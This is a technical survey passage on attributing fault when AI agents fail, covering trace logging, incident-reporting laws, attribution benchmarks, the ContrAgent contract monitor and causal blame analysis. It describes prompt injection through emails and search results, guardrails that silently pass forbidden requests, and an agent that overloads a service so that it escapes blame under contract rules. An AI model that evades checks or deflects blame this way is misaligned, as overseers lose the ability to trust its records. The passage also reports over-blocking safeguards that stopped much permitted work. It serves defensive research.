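As a safeguard, the tool's supplier can keep a second, independent log of each call. If the two logs differ, at least one is wrong. There may be no second company to log what passes between the harness and the model, but an independent recorder can do so. Chen and colleagues collected their own traces with a small program placed between each agent and its model. It copied every request and response and required no change to the agent's code.

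*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also recommends logs that make unauthorised changes detectable. Such a log can reveal later changes to an entry, but it cannot show that the entry was true when written.

Logs also expire. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A traveller who asks for a refund six weeks after booking might therefore find the log already deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

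Sidhu and colleagues find that evidence of an incident may also be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and that no single organisation sees all of it. Automated monitoring misses many incidents. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered "downstream attribution". This is different from attributing fault, since NVIDIA's measure is a watermark that identifies content as the output of its models.

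### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some incident reports, but all three focus on severe harm or danger.

| Law | Start date | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | originally August 2026 (see below) | death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
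| California SB 53 | January 2026 | "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

The EU and California deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues. The New York deadline and start date come from "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), which adds that the duty covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

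The EU law is the only one of the three with a general duty to log what a system does. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council both backed delaying them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

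These laws would record little about the environment. The EU logging duty covers only the logs a company controls, so it does not require a hotel or an ordinary payment tool to record its part. The European Commission's reporting template includes details that identify the AI product, such as its serial number and software version, along with what went wrong with the system and the likely cause. Sidhu and colleagues propose a fuller template, with a separate entry for each system that may have contributed and a field for interactions between them.

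California's definition is narrower still and covers four kinds of event: access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither a $5,000 refund nor a nonrefundable hotel room would normally trigger a report under any of the three laws. For everyday failures, the parties have to require the records in their own legal agreements.

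### How accurately people and models find the fault

Even with good records, someone has to find the fault. Researchers have tested this mostly on systems in which several agents share a task, and mostly without contracts. In these tests, a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step (a single turn) at which that agent made the decisive mistake.

Zhang and colleagues started this line of work with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts labelled each run with the one agent and one step at fault. They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. Labelling took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

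Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. The best method for naming the agent, which gave the model the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step, which revealed the log one step at a time, was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. With the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero.

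Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant dataset to test how much it helps to have better records. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems. For each run, it includes everything each agent received and produced, and a working copy of the system so that an investigator can replay the run.

| Dataset | What GPT-4o had | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
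| TraceElephant | outputs only | about 54% | about 17% |
| TraceElephant | full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The comparison within TraceElephant is the most informative because it uses the same model and runs throughout. Full traces nearly doubled the accuracy of naming the step at fault. Replay, which lets the investigator correct a suspect step and watch what follows, raised accuracy only slightly further. These results depend on giving the model the task's correct answer or telling it whether the work passed its tests. Without that information, its accuracy with full traces fell to 59.1% for naming the agent and 26.1% for naming the step.

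GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still finds that every method it compares is markedly less accurate at naming the step than at naming the agent.

Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, begin with the type of error instead of the agent. For each type on a fixed list, their method gives the model a statement such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements in the trajectory". The model decides whether the full log supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled, and names an agent only in the first case.

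Qiao and colleagues measure performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a method names the wrong agents or misses the right ones. They do not measure accuracy in naming the step. With GPT-4.1, the method raised the score for naming agents from 37.5 to 49.5 on a dataset called Aegis-Bench, compared with asking the model for the agent and error directly. On Who&When the score barely changed, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 55.6 to 43.3. Scores for naming both the right agent and the right type of error were much lower, below 8 without extra training and about 12 at best with it.

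*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to using contracts, and credits the idea to Findler and Felleisen's work on blame between pieces of code. Its method estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent preserved the meaning of its source, avoided treating uncertain information as fact and respected the task's requirements. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest apart of the US presidents' birthplaces. An agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The check places the fault with that agent, not with the program or anything that later repeated the error.

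Across 1,228 failed runs, the model named the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often with this method than when it was given the whole log at once. Telling the model only which steps depended on which had mixed results, but adding the checks improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four groups of runs that Guo and colleagues tested. Asking what obligation each agent had to its source therefore helps, even when the model has to infer that obligation.

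### Labels that already assume a duty

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and the labelling rules depend on assumptions about what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose a search agent invents a fact at step 4, and a checking agent approves it at step 6. Under the Who&When rule, the search agent is responsible, because step 4 is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Under the TraceElephant rule, the checking agent is responsible, because the system could still have recovered until that agent, whose job was to catch such errors, missed this one. A model that blames the search agent would be marked correct on Who&When but incorrect on TraceElephant.

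The Who&When instructions also leave no way to blame the environment, because the expert must choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. If a run failed because a website was down, the expert would still have to blame an agent. Under a contract that assumed a working website, the agent would not be at fault. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses a fixed rule to assign fault in searches where a user's agent consults other agents that hold documents. The user's agent is at fault if it never contacted an agent with the right document. Otherwise, the agents holding the documents are at fault. This rule works like a contract, although the agents' suppliers never agreed to it.

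Without such a rule, experts often disagree. Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs, with no guidance on what counted as the right approach (*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*). Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code.

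In et al. conclude that the poor results on Who&When come from requiring one correct answer rather than from weak models. Their evidence supports only part of this. The models they tested ranked suspicious steps much as the experts did and far better than chance, but ranking steps is easier than identifying the single one at fault.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because contracts are missing, since experts who read the same log can agree on what an agent did and still differ on what it should have done. Chen and colleagues gave experts a shared definition of the decisive step, and their independent labels reached an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies measured agreement differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. A written contract could settle whether the agent had to search the web first, but the experts would still have to agree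 on whether it had followed a vague instruction.

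## Deciding whether the agent or the environment broke the contract first

Once the parties have a contract and a trace, a program can compare the two. The fullest implementation for AI agents is ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built for contracts like the one in their refund example. ContrAgent can check each action before it takes effect or replay the record of a finished run. The checking doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gives the same verdict.

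### How the check works

Each entry in the trace holds one of the agent's calls and the tool's reply. ContrAgent applies a fixed set of yes-or-no tests, called predicates, to each entry. One predicate checks whether the agent called a given tool, another whether an amount is within a limit, and another whether a reply matches a pattern. Counters keep running totals, such as the number of transfers so far.

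A contract combines these predicates using four operators about time: next, eventually, always and until. Xiao and colleagues give examples such as these:

- No refund happens until a policy check has happened, or no refund happens at all.
- Once the money-laundering check has run, the file never changes again.
- The number of transfers is always at most two.

For each of these rules, and for a fourth about untrusted content, they wrote a trace that breaks the rule even though each call would be acceptable on its own. ContrAgent caught all four violations, which a filter that checks one call at a time cannot detect.

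ContrAgent turns each contract into two automata, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee. An automaton processes the trace one action at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a limited number, such as "no approval yet". As in the travel contract, the assumption may use only predicates that the environment determines, such as those about the content of a tool's reply.

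After each action, a formula is either certain to hold however the run continues, certain to fail, holding so far, or failing so far. The rule "never refund more than $42" is holding so far until the agent refunds more, after which it is certain to fail. The rule "confirm every refund" is failing so far after each refund, but a later confirmation can make it hold again.

The verdict is IDLE (not in force) once the assumption is certain to fail, FAIL (broken) if the guarantee is certain to fail but the assumption is not, and ACTIVE otherwise.

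An unmet obligation, such as a missing confirmation, leaves the verdict open until the run ends, when ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything still pending. An assumption can also stay open. If the contract assumes that the policy service will eventually confirm each refund, any finding against the agent is provisional until the run ends.

An agent usually has many contracts, so ContrAgent gives two overall verdicts. The environment has failed if at least one contract is IDLE, and the agent has failed if at least one is FAIL. Both can fail in the same run. For example, the policy service might return a corrupt limit while the agent breaks a separate rule about customers' passwords.

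### A $50 refund against a $42 limit

In the worked example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids any refund before it, and limits refunds to $42. After the approval arrives, the agent proposes to refund $50. ContrAgent tests the proposal before the payment tool runs. The amount is over the limit, and nothing the agent does later could make the guarantee true again, so the verdict is FAIL. ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the trace, and tells the agent which contract it would have broken and why.

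The assumption in this example is "true", which no environment can violate. The verdict can therefore only be ACTIVE or FAIL, and the example doesn't show how to divide fault between the agent and the environment. To divide fault, the contract needs the assumption that Xiao and colleagues use when they first describe the refund agent, which is that the policy service provides valid authorisation information.

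### When the environment fails after the agent

Suppose nobody ran ContrAgent live, and an investigator replays the log afterwards. At step 1, the agent refunds $50 despite a valid limit of $42. At step 2, the policy service returns an invalid authorisation for another customer.

| After | Assumption | Guarantee | ContrAgent's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | holds so far | certain to fail | FAIL |
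| step 2 | certain to fail | certain to fail | IDLE |
| end of run | false | false | IDLE |

The final verdict clears the agent because of something that happened after its mistake. The plain rule, "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", gives the same result when the investigator applies it to the whole trace. If ContrAgent had been running live, it would have stopped the refund at step 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that the live check and the final verdict agree on "never" guarantees like this one, but only for runs where the assumption holds to the end.

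This is a serious weakness for agents that work for hours or days. The longer a run lasts, the more likely a tool is to fail, and one failure near the end could excuse everything the agent did before it.

The remedy is Abadi and Lamport's one-step-longer rule, which requires that, for every n ≥ 0:

if A holds through step n, then G holds through step n + 1

The plain rule must also hold for the run as a whole. In the refund case, nothing has happened yet at n = 0, so the assumption cannot have failed and the guarantee must hold through step 1. The agent overpaid at step 1, so it broke the contract regardless of what the service did later.

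| Agent overpays at | Service fails at | Plain rule, whole trace | One step longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | never | broken | broken |
| step 1 | step 2 | not in force | broken |
| step 2 | step 1 | not in force | not in force |
| step 3 | step 3 | not in force | broken |

The last row shows why the guarantee must hold for one step longer than the assumption. Without that extra step, two components that failed at the same moment could each be excused by the other's failure. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two processes, one of which must keep c at 0 provided that d stays at 0, while the other must keep d at 0 provided that c does. Under the stronger rule, whichever process changes its value first has broken its contract, because its own assumption had not yet failed. If both processes obey the rule, neither value ever changes.

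Abadi and Lamport argue that the plain rule and the stronger one allow exactly the same implementations. A system could exploit the plain rule only by breaking its guarantee knowing that the environment would fail later, and a system cannot predict an environment it does not control. They prefer the stronger rule because it makes proofs about combined systems simpler. For an investigator, though, the choice of rule can decide whether the agent is at fault, because the plain rule excuses an agent that overpays by mistake if the environment happens to fail later.

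ContrAgent's record format can also hide which side failed first. Since a call and its reply share one entry, the assumption and the guarantee may appear to fail at the same step in a replay, even though the agent sent the call before the service replied. ContrAgent checks the assumption first, so it would return IDLE. Abadi and Lamport expect no single step to break both sides, because each step should belong to one component. The investigator should therefore number requests and replies separately.

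With that change, the investigator replays the trace one step at a time, notes the first step at which each formula becomes certain to fail, and compares the two steps. ContrAgent already calculates a verdict after every step, so the investigator can use the first verdict that isn't ACTIVE instead of the last verdict. Close cases need to be checked by hand, because ContrAgent sometimes reports a violation later than the step where it became certain.

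An older design fixes each monitor's verdict at the first violation. Ahrendt, Henrio and Oortwijn (2019), in *Who is to Blame?*, gave each component of a distributed program its own monitor with two end states, "my fault" and "not my fault". In their banking example, the server's monitor enters "not my fault" if a client tries to withdraw money without logging in, and "my fault" if the server lets the same user log in twice. The monitors don't need to communicate. If the contracts fit together, a "not my fault" in one monitor matches a "my fault" in another, and an investigator can follow the chain to the component that misbehaved. However, a monitor cannot distinguish another component's error from a fault in the network between them.

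Deciding who failed first also requires the failure to have a definite time, and an omission may not have one. Abadi and Lamport change their example so that each process must eventually set its value to 1 if the other does. Both can then wait forever, and neither is ever the first to fail. An agent and an approval service could get stuck in the same way, each waiting for the other to make contact. A deadline solves this problem. If the contract assumes a reply within 30 seconds of each request, the assumption fails when 30 seconds pass without one.

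### When the agent brings about the failure

Abadi and Lamport's argument about prediction doesn't cover a component that can make its environment fail. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that synthesis tools produce such components in practice. These tools take an assumption and a guarantee and automatically produce a controller that satisfies the rule "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". The controllers regularly satisfy the rule by making the assumption false.

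In their example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The first robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. It may assume that the second robot keeps returning to the other two corners, and so never blocks the middle passage permanently. A sensible controller would have the robots take turns. An existing tool instead produced a controller that waits for the second robot to move up, then parks the first robot in the lower left corner forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to keep returning to its own corners. It therefore satisfies its specification without ever visiting the upper left corner.

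The one-step-longer rule doesn't help here, because both robots' obligations are open-ended and neither fails at a particular moment. Majumdar and colleagues instead require that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to satisfy its assumption, and they give an algorithm that builds controllers with this property. But the property depends on what could have happened next, so nobody can establish it from a single trace.

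An agent can also provoke an environment failure that occurs at an identifiable time. Suppose a refund agent sends the policy service thousands of requests in a minute. The service overloads and returns wrong limits, and the agent then overpays. The service failed first, so even the stronger rule clears the agent. Restricting assumptions to events that the environment controls does not prevent this outcome, because the service controls its replies even when the agent has overloaded it.

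The drafter can close this gap by adding to the guarantee a limit on requests, which ContrAgent's counters can check. An agent that floods the service with requests then breaks the contract before the service fails. A ban on changing the service's settings or permissions would work the same way. But such clauses cover only the ways of disrupting the service that the drafter thought of.

For other routes, the investigator can replay the run with the agent's conduct changed. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a version of this for cases where one party's misconduct makes a compliant party look involved. The investigator declares a reference policy for the suspect, such as the vendor's own agent with a clean prompt, and then looks for a smallest set of departures from that policy that, when corrected, removes the finding against the other party. In the refund case, if the service gives correct limits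 whenever the agent makes a normal number of requests, the agent caused the failure. The answer depends on the reference policy, so *AUDITA* requires that either the parties register it before the incident or the investigator disclose it.

*CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents already in use, also recommends controlled replays, in which the investigator changes the model, the written procedure and the tools one at a time. If the replays don't isolate the cause, the investigator records it as unknown. The aim is to avoid retraining a model to work around a broken tool.

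### How well ContrAgent detects violations

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks. Xiao and Liu have a commercial interest in the results because they are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent. On its package page, Sponsio promises "unbreakable, deterministic agent contracts" that take under 0.01 milliseconds to enforce. ContrAgent met that speed in a synthetic test with a single contract. On the benchmarks with dozens of contracts, the typical check took 0.1 to 0.6 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes.

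SOPBench was the only live test. It covers seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library, and each task comes with an operating procedure that either permits or forbids what the user wants. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it does not carry out. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each setting.

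| Condition | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

ContrAgent prevented nearly all forbidden actions while rarely blocking permitted ones, whereas the two alternatives blocked much legitimate work. The difference was largest for complicated procedures. With ten or more constraints, the agent that had the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, prompting achieved 45% safety while ContrAgent stayed at 98%, although ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%.

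ContrAgent did less well on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. It detected about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to violations that their contracts didn't cover, because correcting the most influential predicate by hand improved detection by only 0.3 percentage points. An investigator working from logs should expect a detection rate closer to 75% than to 98%.

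R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them unsafe. Using contracts drawn from the benchmark's own list of risks, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score was 91.8, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o and about 89 for people. A newer method that uses a language model as the judge scored higher. ContrAgent missed cases in which the harm lay in the meaning of what the agent wrote.

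τ²-bench normally scores only whether a customer-service agent leaves the database in the right state. Xiao and colleagues also checked 4,464 runs on the benchmark against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 reached the right state on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the setting, but never without breaking at least one rule. Much of this came from a single rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude completed 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecom tasks four times without a violation. A count of breaches is therefore a poor measure of how serious they are.

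AgentDojo tests prompt injection by hiding an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 22 models and checked whether ContrAgent would have blocked the harmful calls. Its contracts block an action with outside effects, such as sending money, if the recipient's details came from a tool's reply and are not among the task's legitimate targets. Across the models, the attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and ContrAgent wrongly interfered with 0.8% of legitimate tasks. The contracts relied on the benchmark's records of legitimate targets, and a deployer would have to compile its own. A second set of contracts cut the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues had derived those contracts from the same attacks.

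Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some merely distracted the agent from its task, and others made it give a harmful answer in its own words. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose details all looked legitimate. The test treats any call provoked by an injection as one to stop, but it doesn't determine whether the agent had a duty to resist the injection.

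### Whether the split itself is correct

All four benchmarks test whether ContrAgent can detect or prevent a violation, but none checks its agent-or-environment verdicts against known correct answers. On τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues left out the rules that depend on facts in the environment's database, which are the most likely to raise the question of whether the agent or the environment broke the contract first. Ahrendt and colleagues' monitors are no better tested, because their case study, a distributed storage system, produced no violations.

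How failures are divided between the agent and its environment greatly affects how people judge agents. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorted failed τ²-bench runs by main cause, using a language model whose categories a researcher had reviewed. With human users, agents succeeded in 61% of runs, or 75% after excluding failures caused by the user or the environment. If the 75% was calculated by dropping those runs from the total, they made up nearly half of all failures.

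The closest thing to a test of the split is *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. The researchers collected 50 failed runs by coding agents. People labelled the first error that mattered in each run, assigning fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader (the program that scores the task). The median record was 286,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Claude Opus 4.8, judging without a contract, scored 0.471 out of 1 on F1. Its score rose to 0.608 when the researchers told it over three further turns to look for evidence it had not yet read, but only to 0.479 when they simply asked it to reconsider.

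These scores cover the whole category of failure, so they don't show how often the judge chose correctly between the agent and the environment. But they suggest that a judge often blames a plausible party before it has read enough. A contract reduces this problem by specifying which events to look for.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications, so they didn't have to rely on people's labels. The faults included a dead tool, a corrupted reply and a disabled guardrail. Language models then read the traces, again without contracts. The best model was DeepSeek-v4-pro, whose first guess at the faulty component was right in 31% of cases. Its top three guesses included the right type of fault for 24 of 25 dead tools, but for only 1 of 25 disabled guardrails.

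A disabled guardrail is hard to spot because it records a normal "pass" for a request it should have blocked. Giving the models a fault-free run for comparison did not help. Zhang and colleagues explain that a false pass looks the same as a real one unless the reader knows the request should have been rejected. The refund agent's policy service could fail the same way by approving a refund that the shop's rules forbid. A reader can recognize the false approval if the contract states those rules and the record contains the facts needed to apply them.

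All the faults in this experiment lay outside the agents' own reasoning, so it covers only half of the question. A direct test of whether the contract blames the right side would plant faults in both the agent and the environment, in a known order, and compare the contract's verdict with the planted faults. It should include runs in which the environment fails just after the agent, because ContrAgent's final verdict is wrong on those runs.

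## When several parts are at fault

Identifying the faulty components is not enough to explain a failure. Some may have broken their contracts without affecting the outcome, and others may have broken theirs only because another component failed first.

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) takes an example of a breach with no effect from the film *Flight*. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, during which the plane goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the plane dived because the maintenance staff had not replaced a part. The difference matters for the penalty, because a pilot might lose their licence for flying drunk but could go to prison for causing a fatal crash.

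One breach can lead to another, as in the travel agent example. The agent's draft contract requires it to book one room per night and does not let it assume that the booking tool's error messages are true. Suppose the tool reports that a payment failed when it actually went through, and the agent books a second room for the same night. The tool and the agent have both broken their contracts, but the agent would probably have stopped at one room if the tool had reported correctly.

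To separate such cases, an investigator asks whether the failure would still have happened if a particular component had behaved correctly.

### Two faults in an operating theatre

*Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to answer that question from a single trace. The method was developed with medical devices in mind, where running the system again may be too expensive or may endanger a patient.

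In their example, a surgeon uses a laser while a ventilator supplies the patient with oxygen. A coordinator checks whether the oxygen level in the patient's blood is below a threshold. If it is, the coordinator must command the laser off and the ventilator on. Otherwise, it must command the reverse. Two controllers pass these commands to the devices. The whole system must keep the ventilator on whenever blood oxygen is low, and must never have both devices on, because a laser can start a fire in concentrated oxygen.

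On the trace, the oxygen level is 98 and the threshold is 95.

| Component | Received | Should have sent | Sent | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 98 and 95 | laser on, ventilator off | laser off, ventilator on | yes |
| Laser controller | off | off | on | yes |
| Ventilator controller | on | on | on | no |

Both devices are on, so the system has failed, and two of its three components are faulty. To test a suspect, the investigator keeps the original readings of 98 and 95 and works out what would have followed if the suspect had been correct. Wang and colleagues use four rules:

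- A replaced component may give any output that its contract allows.
- A component that kept its contract, and still receives the same input, gives the same output as before.
- A component that kept its contract, but now receives a different input, may give any output that its contract allows for the new input.
- A faulty component that the investigator has not replaced repeats its recorded output, whatever it now receives.

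| Replaced | Coordinator's commands | Laser | Ventilator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laser controller | laser off, ventilator on | off | on | safe |
| coordinator | laser on, ventilator off | on | off | safe |
| both | laser on, ventilator off | on | off | safe |

In this example each replacement leads to exactly one possible trace. When a contract allows several outputs, a replacement leads to several traces, and the failure may disappear from only some of them. Wang and colleagues therefore define a ratio for each set A of faulty components:

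p(A) = |Corr(A)| / |TR(A)|

TR(A) is the set of all traces that could have followed after replacing the components in A, and Corr(A) contains those in which the system no longer fails. A is a contributory cause if p(A) is above 0, meaning the failure disappears from at least some traces. Wang and colleagues blame A only if p(A) = 1, meaning the failure disappears from every trace. A culprit set is one that passes this stricter test and has no smaller subset that also passes.

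All three replacements have p = 1, so the surgical example has two culprit sets, the laser controller alone and the coordinator alone. The pair is not a culprit set because correcting either one is enough.

A program can carry out this search by using a theorem prover to check, for each set of suspects, whether any reconstructed trace still contains the failure. If none does, the set has p = 1. The number of sets roughly doubles with each additional faulty component, so ten faulty components give 1,023 sets to test. The result also depends on whether the contracts fit together. If the coordinator's contract had mistakenly allowed the commands it sent, only the laser controller would have been faulty, and it would have received all the blame.

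Wang and colleagues suggest that culprit sets can save money on maintenance, since replacing one set is enough. This is risky in a hospital. If only the laser controller were replaced, the coordinator would still send wrong commands, and a wrong command when oxygen is low could leave the patient without a ventilator. Replacing a culprit set would have prevented one past failure, but may not prevent a different one.

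Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu (2019), in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, add a separate test of whether a component's fault would have caused the failure by itself if everything else had been correct. In the surgical example, neither fault would have, because a correct laser controller would have obeyed the coordinator's "off" and a correct coordinator would have turned the ventilator off.

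The same analysis applies to the search agent that invents a fact and the checking agent that approves it. Chen and colleagues blame only the checking agent, but correcting either agent would have prevented the failure, so each forms a culprit set. A label that can name only one agent omits the other.

### How much of the trace may change

The result also depends on how much of the recorded trace the investigator allows the correction to change. Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet (2010), in *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation*, proposed an earlier framework for finding which contract violations caused a failure. As Wang and colleagues interpret it, the investigator must keep the inputs and outputs of every correct component exactly as recorded. The suspect is to blame if the system failure disappears in every trace that fits those recordings and in which the suspect behaves correctly.

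Wang and colleagues object with a second version of the surgical example. Each controller now passes its command through one more component, which works correctly. The system's only requirement is that the laser be on when oxygen is at or above the threshold and off otherwise. Oxygen is again 98, and the coordinator correctly sends "laser on, ventilator off". Both controllers reverse their commands. The system fails because the laser stays off, regardless of what the ventilator does.

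To test the ventilator controller under the 2010 rule, the investigator must keep both the coordinator's "off" upstream of it and the "on" that the next component received downstream. The controller could only fit both signals by turning "off" into "on", which is its fault, so no trace exists in which it behaves correctly. The rule's condition applies to every such trace, so it is trivially true when there are none, and the investigator blames a controller that had no influence on the failure. Wang and colleagues let the correction travel on to the next component, and their only culprit set contains the laser controller.

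They admit that the example is contrived. Keeping the correct components fixed also spares the investigator from guessing how a component would have handled an input it did not receive. To let a correction propagate, the investigator has to assume that a component that behaved correctly once would do so again. That assumption is reasonable for a relay that copies "on" and "off", but much less so for an AI agent.

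This assumption settles a question that Graebener and colleagues' verdicts left open about their three-component system: whether M3 would still have returned a wrong output if M2 had sent it a valid value. Wang and colleagues' rules count M3 as correct because its contract was not in force, even though the trace contains no evidence that M3 works. Under these rules, M3 would have returned at most 2 if M2 had been correct, so M2 is the only culprit.

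A harsher rule applies to faulty components that the investigator leaves in place. They repeat their recorded output, so correcting an upstream fault can never remove a fault that followed from it. In the double booking, the agent would still book a second room after the tool correctly reported that the first payment had succeeded. The analysis would attribute the failure to the agent alone, even though the tool misled it. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because the single trace contains no other evidence about how the faulty component behaves.

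The two groups later collaborated on *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis* (Wang, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2015), which shows that the analysis becomes more precise if the investigator can run a copy of a component instead of inferring its behaviour from its contract. A copy of the travel agent could show whether it would have booked the second room. In *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (2017), Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, who are members of the two groups, criticise their field for basing definitions of causality on specific examples. They want the definitions to follow from precisely stated requirements instead. The surgical dispute illustrates the problem, since a contrived example can show that a rule sometimes fails but not how often it would fail in practice.

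### Tracing a failure back through the contracts

Wang and colleagues start with a complete list of faulty components. In a large system, someone has to compile that list, and many of the components on it may have nothing to do with the failure. Graebener and colleagues narrow the search with Pacti, a program that combines component contracts step by step into a contract for the whole system. They extended Pacti to record which clauses in the component contracts each system guarantee came from.

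When a system guarantee fails, the investigator checks only the clauses it depends on. If a component broke a guarantee after receiving bad input, the investigator uses the same records to find which other component should have ruled that input out. In the driverless-car scenario, five of the system's 212 guarantees failed, so the investigator had 50 clauses to check. The method finds every faulty component behind a failure if the log is complete and no faulty component violated another's assumption.

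The search begins with a system failure, so it cannot find latent faults, those that have not yet caused one. Suppose the surgical coordinator sends the same wrong commands at an oxygen level of 98, but the laser controller works. The laser is off and the ventilator is on, which breaks neither of the system's rules. The hospital could use this coordinator for months and discover the fault only when the laser controller also failed. The search also misses two faults that cancel each other out, for the same reason.

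Finding latent faults requires checking component contracts during successful runs. This is practical for AI agents because ContrAgent's checks add almost no delay.

### When both parties fail at once

Under a single assume-guarantee contract, the two sides can never both be at fault, which is awkward when they must act together. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi et al., 2023) instead uses one contract for two parties who act simultaneously. The contract consists of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and an action succeeds only if both parties attempt it.

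In the paper's example, two factory robots must lift a package together. One possible contract places the obligation to lift on robot A.

| Robot A | Robot B | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| does not try | does not try | A |
| does not try | tries | A |
| tries | does not try | B |

If A does not try, B no longer has any duty to help. Kharraz and colleagues call blame for not acting "passive" and blame for attempting something forbidden "active."

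Double blame arises when the contract contains two obligations for the same moment. Suppose a refund agent must attach the customer's file and get a manager's approval. The agent asks for approval but does not attach the file, and the manager ignores the request. The agent is to blame for the missing file and the manager for the missing approval. Neither failure excuses the other, and asking which came first makes no sense.

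A contract can also fail through the fault of whoever wrote it rather than of either party, for example when it both requires and forbids the same action. Kharraz and colleagues give each party a "mistake score" that counts its breaches, including those it later put right. The score helps to compare runs, but it doesn't measure each party's share of responsibility. A party that committed two of three breaches is not necessarily responsible for two-thirds of the harm, since one of its breaches may have been trivial.

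### From culprit sets to shares

People who have to split a bill want a number for each party. One of the two well-known ways to calculate it is Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility. A fault's degree is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other faults that someone would have to correct before the outcome depended on the fault in question. In the surgical example, correcting the laser controller alone prevents the failure, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. The coordinator's degree is also 1. The two degrees add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of one failure.

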